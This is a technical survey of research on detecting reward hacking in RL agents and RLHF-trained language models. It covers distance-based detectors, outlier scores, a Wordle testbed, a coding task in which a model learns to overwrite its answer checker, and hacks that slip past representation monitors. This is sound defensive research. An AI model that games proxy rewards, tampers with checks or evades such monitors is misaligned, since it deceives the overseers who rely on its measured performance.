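2. At every tenth step in traffic, or every step in COVID, take the state the unknown policy has reached. Calculate the probabilities that each policy gives to the possible actions in that state.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
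4. Combine the distances into one score, using either their mean or their range.

There are two choices of distance. With P and Q as the two action distributions and M as their average, they are

Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

Hellinger distance = 1 − Σ √(P(a) · Q(a)), summed over the actions a.

The second is usually called the squared Hellinger distance. Both are zero when the distributions are identical. The maximum is ln 2 (about 0.69) for Jensen-Shannon and 1 for Hellinger.

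For example, suppose that on a given day the trusted policy has a 10% chance of tightening restrictions, an 80% chance of keeping them the same and a 10% chance of loosening them, while the unknown policy's chances are 60%, 30% and 10%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.16 and the Hellinger distance is 0.17.

The mean and the range of the Hellinger distance can rank policies in opposite orders. A policy with a distance of 0.17 on 10 days out of 200, and zero on the others, has a mean of 0.008 and a range of 0.17. A policy with a distance of 0.02 every day has a higher mean, 0.02, but a range of zero.

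These are the AUROCs:

| Task | Problematic / acceptable policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 7 / 3 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured only near the merge | 9 / 7 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed instead of commute time | 7 / 16 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 / 3 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
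| COVID, no political cost | 6 / 7 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector falls below 60% on at least one task. On the original merging task, where ramp cars stop indefinitely, both mean-based detectors are close to chance. On COVID, mean Jensen-Shannon is slightly worse than chance, but range Hellinger is right on 88.1% of pairs. This may be because the larger policies differ from the trusted one mainly on the few days when they tighten restrictions early, and averaging over 200 days dilutes the difference.

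### How coarse the figures are

The first merging task has 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies, which makes 21 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy. An AUROC of 81.0% means the detector ordered 17 of them correctly, and one more correct pair would raise the AUROC by 4.8 percentage points. A detector that assigned scores at random would order at least 17 pairs correctly about 9% of the time.

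Only three of the fifteen figures are high enough that random scores would reach them less than 5% of the time: the two mean-distance detectors on the bottleneck task (3.2%) and range Hellinger on COVID (1.1%). The two bottleneck results are hardly independent, since both detectors average distances between the same action distributions.

The best detector also varies between tasks, and without labels nobody would know which to use. Choosing the best of the three for each task in hindsight gives an average AUROC of 80.8%, compared with 73.4% for the best single detector, range Hellinger.

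AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a detector needs one to raise an alarm. Pan and colleagues also report the F-1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged policies that are problematic) and recall (the share of problematic policies that are flagged). They give the highest F-1 score over all possible thresholds, and finding it requires labels showing which policies are problematic.

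These scores can overstate how well the detectors work. On the first merging task, all three detectors reach 0.824, the same score as flagging all ten policies. On the bottleneck, the two means reach 0.900, which corresponds to flagging all nine problematic policies and two of the three acceptable ones. Range Hellinger's 0.923 on COVID is more impressive because it corresponds to flagging all six problematic policies and only one of the seven acceptable ones, although the labels determined that threshold too.

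A tester also could not calibrate a 5% threshold on benign policies, because doing so requires at least 19 and no task has more than 16 acceptable ones.

Network size also complicates the results, because large networks tend to hack and the trusted policies are fairly small. In the original merging task, the trusted network has a single hidden layer of four units. Ranking the policies by number of parameters might therefore detect hacking quite well without looking at their behavior. The paper does not report this baseline, so it is hard to know how much the distances improve on it.

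### Comparing where policies end up

Polynomaly's detectors compare actions one state at a time, so they can miss small differences that add up. Suppose a car waiting on the ramp has a 5% chance of merging each second under a trusted policy, but never merges under an unknown policy. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the policies stays at only 0.018, so its range is zero. But after a minute, 95% of cars have merged under the trusted policy and none have under the unknown one.

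*Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), the first version of *Correlated Proxies*, proves that in some environments a policy can act almost identically to the reference policy and still lose nearly all the reward there is to lose, while any optimal policy must act very differently from the reference policy. The paper gives the example of a car on a coastal road beside a cliff. Slightly raising the chance of a sharp turn toward the edge hardly changes the distribution of actions, but it greatly increases how often the car goes over the cliff.

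A visitation-level comparison avoids this problem by measuring how often each policy takes each action in each state. If the reward adds up over states and actions, the total variation distance between these frequencies bounds how much the average reward can change, as it does for single outcomes. The corresponding bound for action-level distances is looser by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the per-step discount. At γ = 0.99, it is 100 times looser.

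The two methods also need different data. An action-level detector needs the trusted policy's action probabilities in states that policy may never reach, where its behavior can be arbitrary. If the demonstrations come from people, the tester can't look up what they would have done there. A visitation-level comparison needs only recorded runs from both policies, but the tester must estimate the difference between two complicated distributions from samples.

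Laidlaw and colleagues do this with a classifier that distinguishes the two policies' states and actions, using its raw output to estimate KL divergence.

They then tested both distances as detectors in four simulators, three of them from Pan and colleagues. The fourth is a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes and can go to a sprinkler that makes all of them look watered. They divided each training run into ten segments and counted a segment as hacking if the policy had a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than the reference policy. This label is closer to the definition used here than Polynomaly's label is.

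| Simulator | True reward, reference policy | True reward, hacking policy | AUROC, visitation KL | AUROC, action KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Traffic merge | −2,280 | −57,380 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Insulin dosing | −72,640 | −599,020 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Visitation-level distance is the better detector in all four simulators, most clearly in insulin dosing, where small dosing errors accumulate. The experiment is also much larger than Polynomaly. If it includes every run with a penalty toward the reference policy (14 strengths, three kinds of penalty and five random seeds), it has about 2,100 segments per simulator, although segments of the same run are not independent.

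However, the near-perfect figures probably overstate how well the method separates hacks from improvements. Many of the runs had a strong penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so they stayed close to it and did not hack, which makes them easy to classify as benign. If 90% of the benign segments were close to the reference policy and the other 10% were improvements exactly as far away as the hacks, the AUROC would be 95% even though the detector could not distinguish improvements from hacks. A harder test would compare hacked and benign policies at equal distance from the reference policy, as the Wordle experiment does.

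The hacks are also extreme. In the merging task, the hacking policy's true reward is about 25 times as negative as the reference policy's. Good results on such hacks do not imply that the method would detect a milder one, such as a policy that made commutes 5% longer.

Neither distance indicates whether a change is good or bad, as the insulin simulator illustrates. Pan and colleagues use the cost of treatment as the true reward and the patient's health risk as the proxy. Their larger networks give more insulin, which lowers the risk but raises the cost, so they count as misaligned. Laidlaw and colleagues instead use health as the true reward and cost as the proxy. A policy that improves health at a higher cost could be a hack in the first study and an improvement in the second, even though its distance from a given reference policy would be the same.

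### When the improvement is also far away

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, include policies that achieve the intended goal. In each of four small gridworlds, they compare three policies:

- a reference policy, trained in a version of the gridworld without the hack
- a hacking policy, trained on the proxy reward
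- an "oracle" policy, trained on the true reward

Each policy's score is its proxy reward minus λ times its visitation-level distance from the reference policy. If λ is too small, the hacking policy scores highest, and if it is too large, the reference policy does. The table gives the share of ten training runs in which some positive λ makes the oracle score highest. Softmax policies choose better actions more often, while near-greedy policies take the best action except for a 5% chance of a random one.

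| Gridworld | Hack | Softmax, either distance | Near-greedy, √chi-squared | Near-greedy, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Collect a +5 bonus repeatedly while moving the box the wrong way | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Absent Supervisor | Take a forbidden shortcut when nobody is watching | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Tomato Watering | Use a bucket that makes everything look like a watered tomato | 0% | 30% | 0% |
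| Rocks and Diamonds | Flip a switch that makes rocks worth +10 instead of −1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all gridworlds, policy types and distances, a suitable λ exists in only 26% of cases. This result is less favorable than the AUROCs of Laidlaw and colleagues, although the two experiments measure different things.

The hacking policy can be farther from the reference than the oracle is even when no suitable λ exists. Suppose the reference policy has a proxy reward of 0, the oracle has a reward of 10 at distance 1, and the hacking policy has a reward of 50 at distance 3. The oracle beats the hacking policy only if λ is above 20, and it beats the reference policy only if λ is below 10. No λ works, yet a detector that used distance alone would correctly rank the hacking policy as more suspicious. Opryshko and colleagues report only whether a suitable λ exists, so their table doesn't show how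 well distance would work as an alarm.

### Outlier scores for single runs

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tested outlier scores on individual runs instead of whole policies. They collected 15,247 runs from 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and gridworlds. Three experts labeled 2,156 of the runs and judged that 21.3% of those involved hacking.

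Three general-purpose outlier detectors had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.71. The best was a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal sequences of states, actions and rewards and flags runs it reconstructs badly. At its chosen threshold, it flagged 67% of the hacked runs, and 72% of its flags were correct.

An ensemble of six specialized detectors did better, with an AUROC of 0.81. But two of the detectors compare the proxy reward with the true reward, which is usually unavailable outside a simulator. Removing either one lowered the AUROC to 0.77, a larger drop than removing any of the other four.

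These figures need some caution because the paper gives the ensemble's AUROC as 0.808 in its tables but 0.863 in a figure caption. When explaining how the reconstruction network was trained, it also describes all 2,156 labeled runs as non-hacking, which contradicts the 21.3% hacking rate.

### Later uses of the simulators

Some later work uses the same simulators to prevent reward hacking instead of detecting it. Liu and colleagues train policies in the traffic and COVID simulators to do well even under unfavorable true rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests ways of correcting the proxy reward in the traffic, COVID and insulin simulators.

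*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds known opportunities for hacking to existing environments, and an automatic check for whether an agent has used them. The labels therefore don't depend on one author's judgment of which policies are problematic, and it is easier to collect many labeled cases. But the check covers only the hacks that the designers planted, so a detector that catches them may still miss hacks that nobody anticipated.

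## A comparison of hacked and benign policies at equal distance

Comparing hacked and benign policies at equal distance from the reference policy can show whether a statistic detects hacking or only distance. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, attempts this comparison with a small language model.

### The game and its flawed reward

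In Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a secret word. After each guess, a green tile marks a letter in the right place, and a yellow tile marks a letter that belongs elsewhere in the word. The player in the study is Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, and it can choose from only 156 words. With so few options, the author could calculate the exact probability of every guess, so the density ratios have no estimation error.

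All the policies descend from one "ancestor", which learned to play by imitating a scripted solver. Reinforcement learning that rewarded solving games then turned the ancestor into the faithful policy, from which the study measures distance. The faithful policy played 2,000 logged games, with a 15% chance of a random word at each guess so that every word could appear.

The true reward gives more credit for solving a game in fewer guesses. The proxy reward scores the tiles, with yellow worth more than green, and averages the score over the game. It is a reasonable proxy for ordinary play, since its correlation with the true reward is 0.67 and the faithful policy scores 1.72 times as much as random play. But a player can exploit it by delaying the solution and collecting yellow tiles.

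The study classifies a policy as hacked if it gets a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than the ancestor. In the final evaluations, all policies played the same 200 secret words.

### Hackers made to order

The first seven attempts to produce hacking used reinforcement learning, and all of them failed. In the early attempts, the exploit earned only about 0.03 to 0.04 more proxy reward than good play, and some runs produced better players. Summing the tile scores during training instead of averaging them eventually raised this advantage to about 1.2. Partway through that run, games lengthened to the maximum of six guesses, but by the end they took fewer than four. Removing the KL penalty did not produce a hacking policy either.

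The author then wrote scripted players that collect yellow tiles and trained the ancestor to imitate them. EleutherAI made a similar change in *Investigating reward hacking*, fine-tuning models on examples of exploits because it was not making progress with reinforcement learning.

Four of the Wordle policies kept their certification, and the study measures the distance of three:

- The severe hacker solves only 12.5% of its games.
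- The light hacker had less training on the same kind of play and solves 24%.
- The late solver imitates a player that collects yellow tiles for about four and a half turns and then tries to win. It solves 64.5% of games, compared with the ancestor's 53%, but it takes longer, and its true reward is 0.207 instead of 0.245.

The late solver is a hack only because the true reward counts guesses. If it counted solved games, the same policy would be an improvement at the same distance. The fall of 0.038 is also small, given that the ancestor's score ranged from 0.245 to 0.297 across evaluations. But it is consistent with the neighboring recipes, where five turns of collecting lowered the true reward by 0.119 and four turns left it about the same (−0.002 and +0.002 in two replications).

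The first four-turn policy originally passed certification with a fall of 0.051. The author withdrew the certification after discovering that different policies had been playing different secret words. The policy remains in the study as truth-neutral, meaning that it raises the proxy without lowering the true reward.

### Effective sample size as an alarm

The effective sample size measures how many games' worth of data the log still provides after its games are reweighted to resemble those of a new policy. The study reports it as a fraction of the 2,000 logged games. Before seeing the results, the author set a threshold of 0.05, or 100 games, below which estimates from the log would be considered unreliable. The first hypothesis was that hacked policies would fall below this threshold and benign ones would not.

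| Policy | Change from the ancestor | Effective sample size | Rare-word share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign drift | Little change | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Failed attempt at hacking | Little change | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Bad policy | Proxy and true reward both fell | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Benign improver | Proxy and true reward both rose | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Truth-neutral policy | Proxy rose, true reward unchanged | 0.00 | 0.12 |
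| Light hacker | Hacked | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Late solver | Hacked | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Severe hacker | Hacked | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The alarm flags all three hacked policies, but it also flags two of the five others. One is the benign improver, which was trained further on the scripted solver's games and reached a true reward of 0.527, more than double the ancestor's. Theory predicts this kind of false alarm when training succeeds. The other is the truth-neutral policy, whose effective sample size also rounds to 0.00, so a stricter threshold would not reliably remove both false alarms.

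The bad policy, fine-tuned on the games with the highest total tile scores, does not trigger the alarm. The author suggests that the policy's changes are spread over many small differences, but came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

An estimate can be accurate even when the effective sample size is low. Reweighting the log gave the correct proxy reward to three decimal places for the benign improver and the severe hacker, but it gave 0.321 instead of 0.443 for the light hacker. Some of the accurate estimates may be luck, but effective sample size also ignores how much the rewards vary. Dutta, Liu and Tang point out in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation* that the same weights can therefore produce estimates with very different errors.

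### The matched control

To separate the effect of hacking from that of distance, the comparison needed a benign policy whose importance weights had about the same variance as a hacker's. The candidates were versions of the benign drift policy at different temperatures. For the severe hacker, a temperature high enough to match the variance cut the solve rate to between 24% and 28%, so the control was no longer benign. For the light hacker, even a temperature of 2.6 was not enough to match the variance.

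The late solver did have a match. At a temperature of 0.8, the drift policy's variance ratio was 0.84, within the allowed factor of two. Its true reward was 0.347, compared with 0.256 for the faithful policy, so it was clearly benign.

The author split the log into 20 sets of 100 games and calculated six diagnostics on each set for both policies. Four of the diagnostics separated the policies and showed the late solver as more suspicious. The preregistered test was whether a diagnostic tracks hacking more closely than distance. The author used the estimated gap between proxy and true reward as the sign of hacking and the variance of the weights as the measure of distance. A diagnostic passed if its absolute correlation with the gap exceeded its absolute correlation with the variance by more than 0.15.

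| Diagnostic | Comparisons in which the late solver looks more suspicious | Correlation with the gap | Size needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 100% | −0.44 | 0.50 |
| Entropy (evenness) of the weights | 100% | −0.42 | 0.52 |
| Share of weight in the top 1% of games | 100% | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Estimated proxy reward | 70% | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| Largest weight | 20% | 0.25 | 1.07 |
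| Variance of the weights | 9% | 0.10 | 1.15 |

None of the six passed. The author is cautious about the near misses because the estimate of the late solver's gap uses the same unstable weights as the diagnostics. Effective sample size could therefore correlate with the gap because one erratic game moves both.

Another problem with the test is that the largest weight and the variance could not have passed it, because correlations cannot exceed 1. The near misses are small enough to be noise, since a correlation of 0.44 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.15 to 0.66 even with 40 independent values. More fundamentally, a policy's real gap does not depend on which logged games are used to estimate it, so correlations across sets for one policy reflect only estimation noise. The comparison between policies involves just two policies. Passing or failing this test is therefore only weak evidence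 about whether a diagnostic can detect hacking.

### Was the distance really equal?

The published figures suggest that the late solver was much farther away than its control. If a log covers a new policy well, the importance weights average about 1. The late solver's largest weight is 63.9, and its effective sample size is below 0.005 of the log, or 10 of 2,000 games. Since the effective number of games is always at least the sum of the weights divided by the largest weight, the weights sum to less than 10 × 63.9 = 639 and average less than 0.32. More than two thirds of the expected weight is missing, because the late solver plays many games of a kind that the log happens not to contain.

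Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the average settles near 1 once the sample is much larger than e^KL, provided the log ratios do not vary too widely. An average this low over 2,000 games suggests a KL divergence of roughly ln 2,000, or 7.6, or more. The same figures imply that the variance of the late solver's weights in the log is at most about 20. If the log covers the control well, a similar variance for the control's weights means that its KL divergence is at most about 3.2.

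This would also explain why effective sample size separated the two policies perfectly. Effective sample size equals m²/(m² + v), where m is the average weight and v is the variance of the weights. When two policies have the same variance, it differs only if their average weights differ, and the late solver's average is low because the log covers that policy poorly. The perfect separation may therefore be a sign that the match failed.

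Ranking policies by the variance of their importance weights in a log can give the wrong order of distance from the faithful policy. The light hacker was trained less than the severe hacker and is presumably closer to the faithful policy, but its weights have at least eight times the variance because one logged game has a weight of 2,041. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that sample variance is an unreliable guide to whether importance sampling has converged.

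EleutherAI had the same difficulty with a larger model, GPT-OSS-20b, when using importance sampling to estimate how often the model would exploit flawed coding tests. Early in training, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude because the sampled reasoning missed the most likely routes to an exploit.

### Words the faithful policy almost never plays

The most promising signal in the Wordle study is the rare-word share in the first table. This is the share of a policy's guesses that the faithful policy would make only through random exploration. The faithful policy guesses each such word with a probability of about 0.15/156, or one in a thousand. The share is at most 0.05 for the benign policies and 0.15 or 0.16 for the hackers. Only 1% of the benign improver's guesses are rare words, even though it has moved far enough from the faithful policy to trigger the effective-sample-size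 alarm.

In theory, the rare-word share might work better than statistics of the logged games because it is measured on what the new policy chooses. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) compares KL divergence measured on the old policy's samples with KL divergence measured on the new policy's samples. If the new policy invents a behavior and uses it 15% of the time, the divergence on the old policy's samples rises by at most −ln 0.85, or about 0.16, however strange the behavior is. On the new policy's samples, the divergence grows without limit as the behavior becomes rarer under the old policy. In a simulation with a moderate benign drift, adding a new behavior in 5% of cases raised the divergence from 0.12 to 0.17 on the old policy's samples and from 0.12 to 0.82 on the new policy's samples.

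Li and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 models on one reward at a time, such as a reward for correct answers or for short answers. Training on the easily exploited rewards produced 2.8 to 23 times as much divergence on the new model's samples as training on correctness did. On the old model's samples, the ratio ranged from 0.2 to 13, so in some cases the exploiting model appeared to have diverged less. These comparisons were made after equal training, so they don't show what happens at equal distance.

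In the Wordle study, the three hackers have the three highest rare-word shares among the eight policies, which would happen by chance one time in 56. But the author noticed the pattern after seeing the data, and the hackers are closely related. The truth-neutral policy is a more serious problem, because its share of 0.12 is much closer to the late solver's 0.15 than to any benign policy's. The two policies learned from nearly the same scripted player, except that the late solver's version collected yellow tiles for half a turn longer. The share may therefore measure how much a policy exploits the proxy, whether or not that does harm.

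The difference in shares could also reflect where the training examples came from. The three policies with low shares came from reinforcement learning or from imitating the same solver that taught the ancestor. The five with high shares came from fine-tuning on games that someone had selected or scripted for high tile scores. EleutherAI reports a similar concern about its own experiment, in which the trend in its estimates perfectly predicted which exploits a model would learn. The comparison models had learned from very different material, which made the task too easy.

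### An experiment that would settle the question

The Wordle results come from one small model, one flawed proxy and, for the measurements on the log, one random seed. All the hackers learned from scripted players, and the matched control differs from the benign drift policy only in temperature, which cannot change how a policy ranks words. A decisive experiment needs hackers that emerge from training and benign policies that are the same except that they had nothing to exploit.

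*Steering RL Training* provides an environment that comes close. In it, Qwen3-4B learns to solve programming problems, but a loophole lets the model's code replace the function that checks the answer. The model exploits or tries to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of its responses before training. After 200 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, it succeeds in about 79%, with no hints or examples of hacking. Closing the loophole gives a natural benign twin, which has the same starting model, problems and training method but hacks about 0% of the time. The experiment could proceed as follows:

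1. Train 20 models with the loophole and 20 without it, using different random seeds, and save each model at regular intervals. At about three hours on four H200 processors per run, this takes about 480 processor-hours.
2. Run the full set of correct tests on every saved model. Count a model as hacked only if it solves fewer problems than the starting model while its proxy reward is higher.
3. Measure each model's KL divergence from the starting model on its own responses, using both models' exact probabilities. Pair hacked and benign models with nearly equal divergence.
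4. Calculate diagnostics chosen in advance, such as the share of responses that the starting model would almost never give, and compute the AUROC with one matched model per run.

With 20 hacked and 20 benign runs, a useless diagnostic would reach an AUROC of 65% only about 5% of the time. Hacked models may also move farther than any benign counterpart, as the severe and light hackers did in Wordle. The experiment should report how many hacked models have no benign match, because leaving them out would restrict the result to milder hacks.

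The experiment needs more than one loophole, because replacing the checking function is very unusual behavior for the starting model. It also needs the two cases missing from the Wordle study that could break the rare-word pattern: a hacker that uses only familiar actions and a benign policy that prefers unfamiliar ones. A tester could create the hacker using best-of-n selection with a score that favors common wrong answers, and the benign policy by rewarding correct programs written in a style the starting model rarely uses. If a diagnostic separates the original pairs but flags the correct programs and misses the familiar wrong answers, it would be detecting unfamiliarity rather than hacking.

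## Experiments in training language models on learned rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is learned, so the designers do not know in advance where it is wrong. The reward model learns only from people's choices between pairs of responses from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, while RLHF moves the policy toward responses that the SFT model rarely writes. If the reward model gets less accurate as the policy moves away from the SFT model, a detected difference between the two models' responses is at least a reason to trust the reward model's scores less.

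### Does distribution shift cause the failure?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced a way to study this without paying for human labels. A large "gold" reward model replaces human labelers, and smaller reward models learn from its choices. The gold score eventually falls as a language model is optimized against one of the smaller models. This fall, called overoptimization, is consistent with distribution shift but does not establish that unfamiliar responses cause it.

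Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this explanation by trying to correct for the shift. They assume that a reward model is too simple to match human preferences everywhere. Training then finds the best fit for responses that the SFT model writes often, which is generally not the best fit for the trained policy's responses. Collecting more comparisons of SFT responses does not help, because even unlimited data would lead to the same fit.

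Their solution is to retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, using importance weights to make them resemble comparisons of the current policy's responses. The weight of a pair is

weight = density ratio of the preferred response × density ratio of the rejected response.

The first experiment used a toy problem in which each action is a point in a square and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. With ordinary training, the reward model soon became worse at ranking pairs of the current policy's actions, and the true reward rose and then fell. Retraining with importance weights made the reward model more accurate near the current policy, and three rounds of training brought the policy close to the optimum without any new labels. Since only the weights on the labels changed, this is good evidence that distribution shift caused much of the failure in this problem.

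The method also helped language models. The table shows how often a gold reward model scored each policy's response higher than a reference response from the dataset.

| Task and model | SFT model | Ordinary RLHF | Corrected, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
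| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

It is less clear that the importance weights caused these gains. Each weight is the product of two density ratios, so the effective sample size shrinks much faster than it does for single responses. If the policy were best-of-4 selection with a continuous reward, 10,000 comparisons would have an effective sample size of about 1,900. For best-of-16, it would be about 150.

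In the language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues keep the weights stable by raising them to the power of 0.001. A pair that has become 10⁴³ times less likely still keeps about 90% of its original weight, so the correction is very slight.

They also changed the KL penalty so that, after each round, it measures distance from the latest policy instead of the SFT model. In a separate comparison on summaries, ordinary RLHF won 59.6% of the time, and changing only the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. These are single runs, and results in the main comparison varied by two or three points between random seeds. The comparison also leaves out a version that retrains the reward model with equal weights, so some of the remaining gain could come from retraining, since a new reward model may make different mistakes.

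The most relevant result for detection is that the corrected policies got higher gold scores than ordinary ones at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. A monitor that measured only KL divergence could not distinguish a better policy from a worse one at the same divergence.

### The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability

The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), from *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, is the closest published method to a two-sample test for reward hacking. It checks for responses that are unusual in the internal representation of a reward model called InfoRM.

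InfoRM has two parts. An encoder converts a prompt and response into a list of 128 or 256 numbers, and a small network calculates the reward from those numbers alone. Training maximizes

log probability of the human choice − β × KL(representation, standard normal distribution),

with the KL term summed over both responses. The encoder describes each response by a normal distribution. The more this differs from the standard normal, the more information it carries about the response and the larger the penalty. The encoder should therefore keep only details that help predict human preferences. Researchers call this design an information bottleneck.

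The detection procedure is as follows:

1. Use the encoder to get representations of responses from the SFT model and from the policy in training.
2. Use the mean and covariance matrix of the SFT representations to calculate each new response's Mahalanobis distance and chi-squared p-value.
3. Report the share of responses with a p-value below 0.01. This share is the MOP.

The researchers trained four models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and plotted their responses to prompts from fifteen datasets, including general chat, factual questions and safety prompts. Responses that GPT-4 labeled as reward hacking were consistently farther from the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) responses than other responses were.

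When the policy trained on an ordinary reward model, the MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4's preference for the policy over the SFT model also declined late in these runs. When the policy trained on InfoRM's scores, the MOP stayed much lower and performance declined less. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM-trained version of Llama2-7B in 55.1% of comparisons and the version trained on the ordinary reward model in 15.6%.

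The researchers also used the MOP to decide when to stop training on the ordinary reward model. Stopping early produced a better Llama2-7B than training to the end or training with a KL penalty. This suggests the MOP rises at about the time training starts to do harm. But they did not compare this method with stopping at a fixed number of steps or a fixed KL divergence, so the MOP may be no better than a simpler signal.

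An appendix on the MOP's reliability shows how the MOP changed during training for Llama2-7B on all fifteen datasets. It does not report how accurately the test identifies hacked responses or how often it raises false alarms. The paper's accuracy table instead shows how often the reward models predict human preferences.

### What GPT-4 counted as hacking

The labels come from GPT-4, which is prompted to check for three faults: severe repetition, overly cautious refusal of a harmless request, and straying far from the topic. The prompt includes only the query and the response, not the proxy reward or what the SFT model would have written.

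These labels identify certain kinds of bad response, whatever their cause. An SFT model can also repeat itself or refuse a harmless request. Labeling the SFT responses with the same prompt would show how many of these faults existed before reinforcement learning, but the plots mark hacked responses only among the trained policy's outputs.

GPT-4's labels can also miss hacks. A confident false answer or a flattering one may have none of the three faults, so GPT-4 would label it normal. If its representation is close to those of the SFT responses, the test will miss the hack too, and the plot will still show a clean separation between hacked and normal responses.

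When the paper compares InfoRM with other reward models, it uses outliers in InfoRM's representation as its evidence of hacking, citing the cost of other evaluations. This comparison assumes that outliers are hacks, so it is not further evidence that they are.

### How many unchanged responses would the test flag?

In theory, the test flags 1% of responses from an unchanged policy, but there are two reasons to expect more.

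First, the researchers filter the SFT representations to make them more normally distributed, keeping only those fairly close to the center. Suppose 5% of SFT responses are unusual but good, such as answers written in code, and the filter removes them. The test would then probably flag all such answers in a new sample, plus 1% of the rest, giving an unchanged policy an MOP of about 6%.

Second, the chi-squared formula assumes that the mean and covariance matrix are known exactly. An estimated covariance matrix partly reflects chance patterns in the sample, which makes new responses look more unusual than they are. With 128 normally distributed features, the test would flag about 14% of new responses from the same SFT model if the estimate came from 1,000 SFT responses, and about 1.4% if it came from 10,000.

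Both problems would affect early and late checkpoints alike, so neither explains why the MOP rises during training. But they make it risky to treat 1% as the normal level. A safer baseline would be the MOP calculated on held-out SFT responses.

The test can also miss large shifts. Suppose there are 128 independent features and training moves one of them by three standard deviations. The best classifier could tell the policies apart with 93% accuracy, but the MOP would rise only from 1% to about 4%, because one feature adds little to a distance that already includes random variation in the other 127. The MOP is therefore less likely than a classifier to flag a policy that has improved in one respect, but more likely to miss a hack that changes only one feature.

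### Hacks are outliers only in some representations

When the researchers repeated the analysis with the internal representation of an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to the responses GPT-4 had labeled as hacked. They conclude that the MOP should be used only with InfoRM.

Even in InfoRM's representation, only Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses from normal ones. The two groups overlapped heavily under ordinary Euclidean distance. Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two lists of numbers, was close to zero for nearly all responses.

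For example, suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 among SFT responses and another has a standard deviation of 0.1. A hack that moves the second feature by 1 hardly changes the Euclidean distance, because the first feature dominates it. The same change counts as ten standard deviations in the Mahalanobis distance.

Whether a hacked response is an outlier therefore depends on the representation and the distance measure as well as the response itself. Here, the evidence for the best combination comes from GPT-4's labels. A tester who uses a different reward model needs new labels to check that the test still works.

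The bottleneck probably helps by removing details such as the topic, which can make a response unusual without making it bad. But it can also remove details that matter. Wang and colleagues argue that any evaluator that reduces complex human values to a simple score will give some very different responses the same score. Their example is a valid proof and a fabricated argument. If InfoRM's encoder also gives these two the same representation, a policy could switch from valid proofs to fabricated arguments without changing the MOP.

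This is a particular concern when the policy trains on InfoRM's own scores, because any hack that InfoRM fails to distinguish from a good response gets a good score and also goes undetected. The test might detect such hacks if it used features from a separate model that plays no part in training.

### Hidden states of the policy

Features could also come from the policy itself. Language models process text in layers, and the numbers each layer produces are called hidden states. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, compared the hidden states of pairs of responses that people had preferred or rejected. Hidden states were more similar when the two responses were both preferred or both rejected than when they differed, and this difference grew in deeper layers. Pairs with more similar hidden states also got more similar scores from a reward model.

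Huang and colleagues then gave the reward model access to the policy's hidden states and updated part of it throughout training. With Llama 3 8B as the policy, the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares chat responses, was 38.2%, versus 30.2% with ordinary training. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate to 26.4%, so the hidden states seem to contain useful information.

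This does not yet make hidden states a detector of reward hacking, which happens where human preferences and reward scores disagree. The analysis does not separate out those cases. Since similarity in hidden states tracks both preferences and scores, it might group a hacked response with good responses because they all score well.

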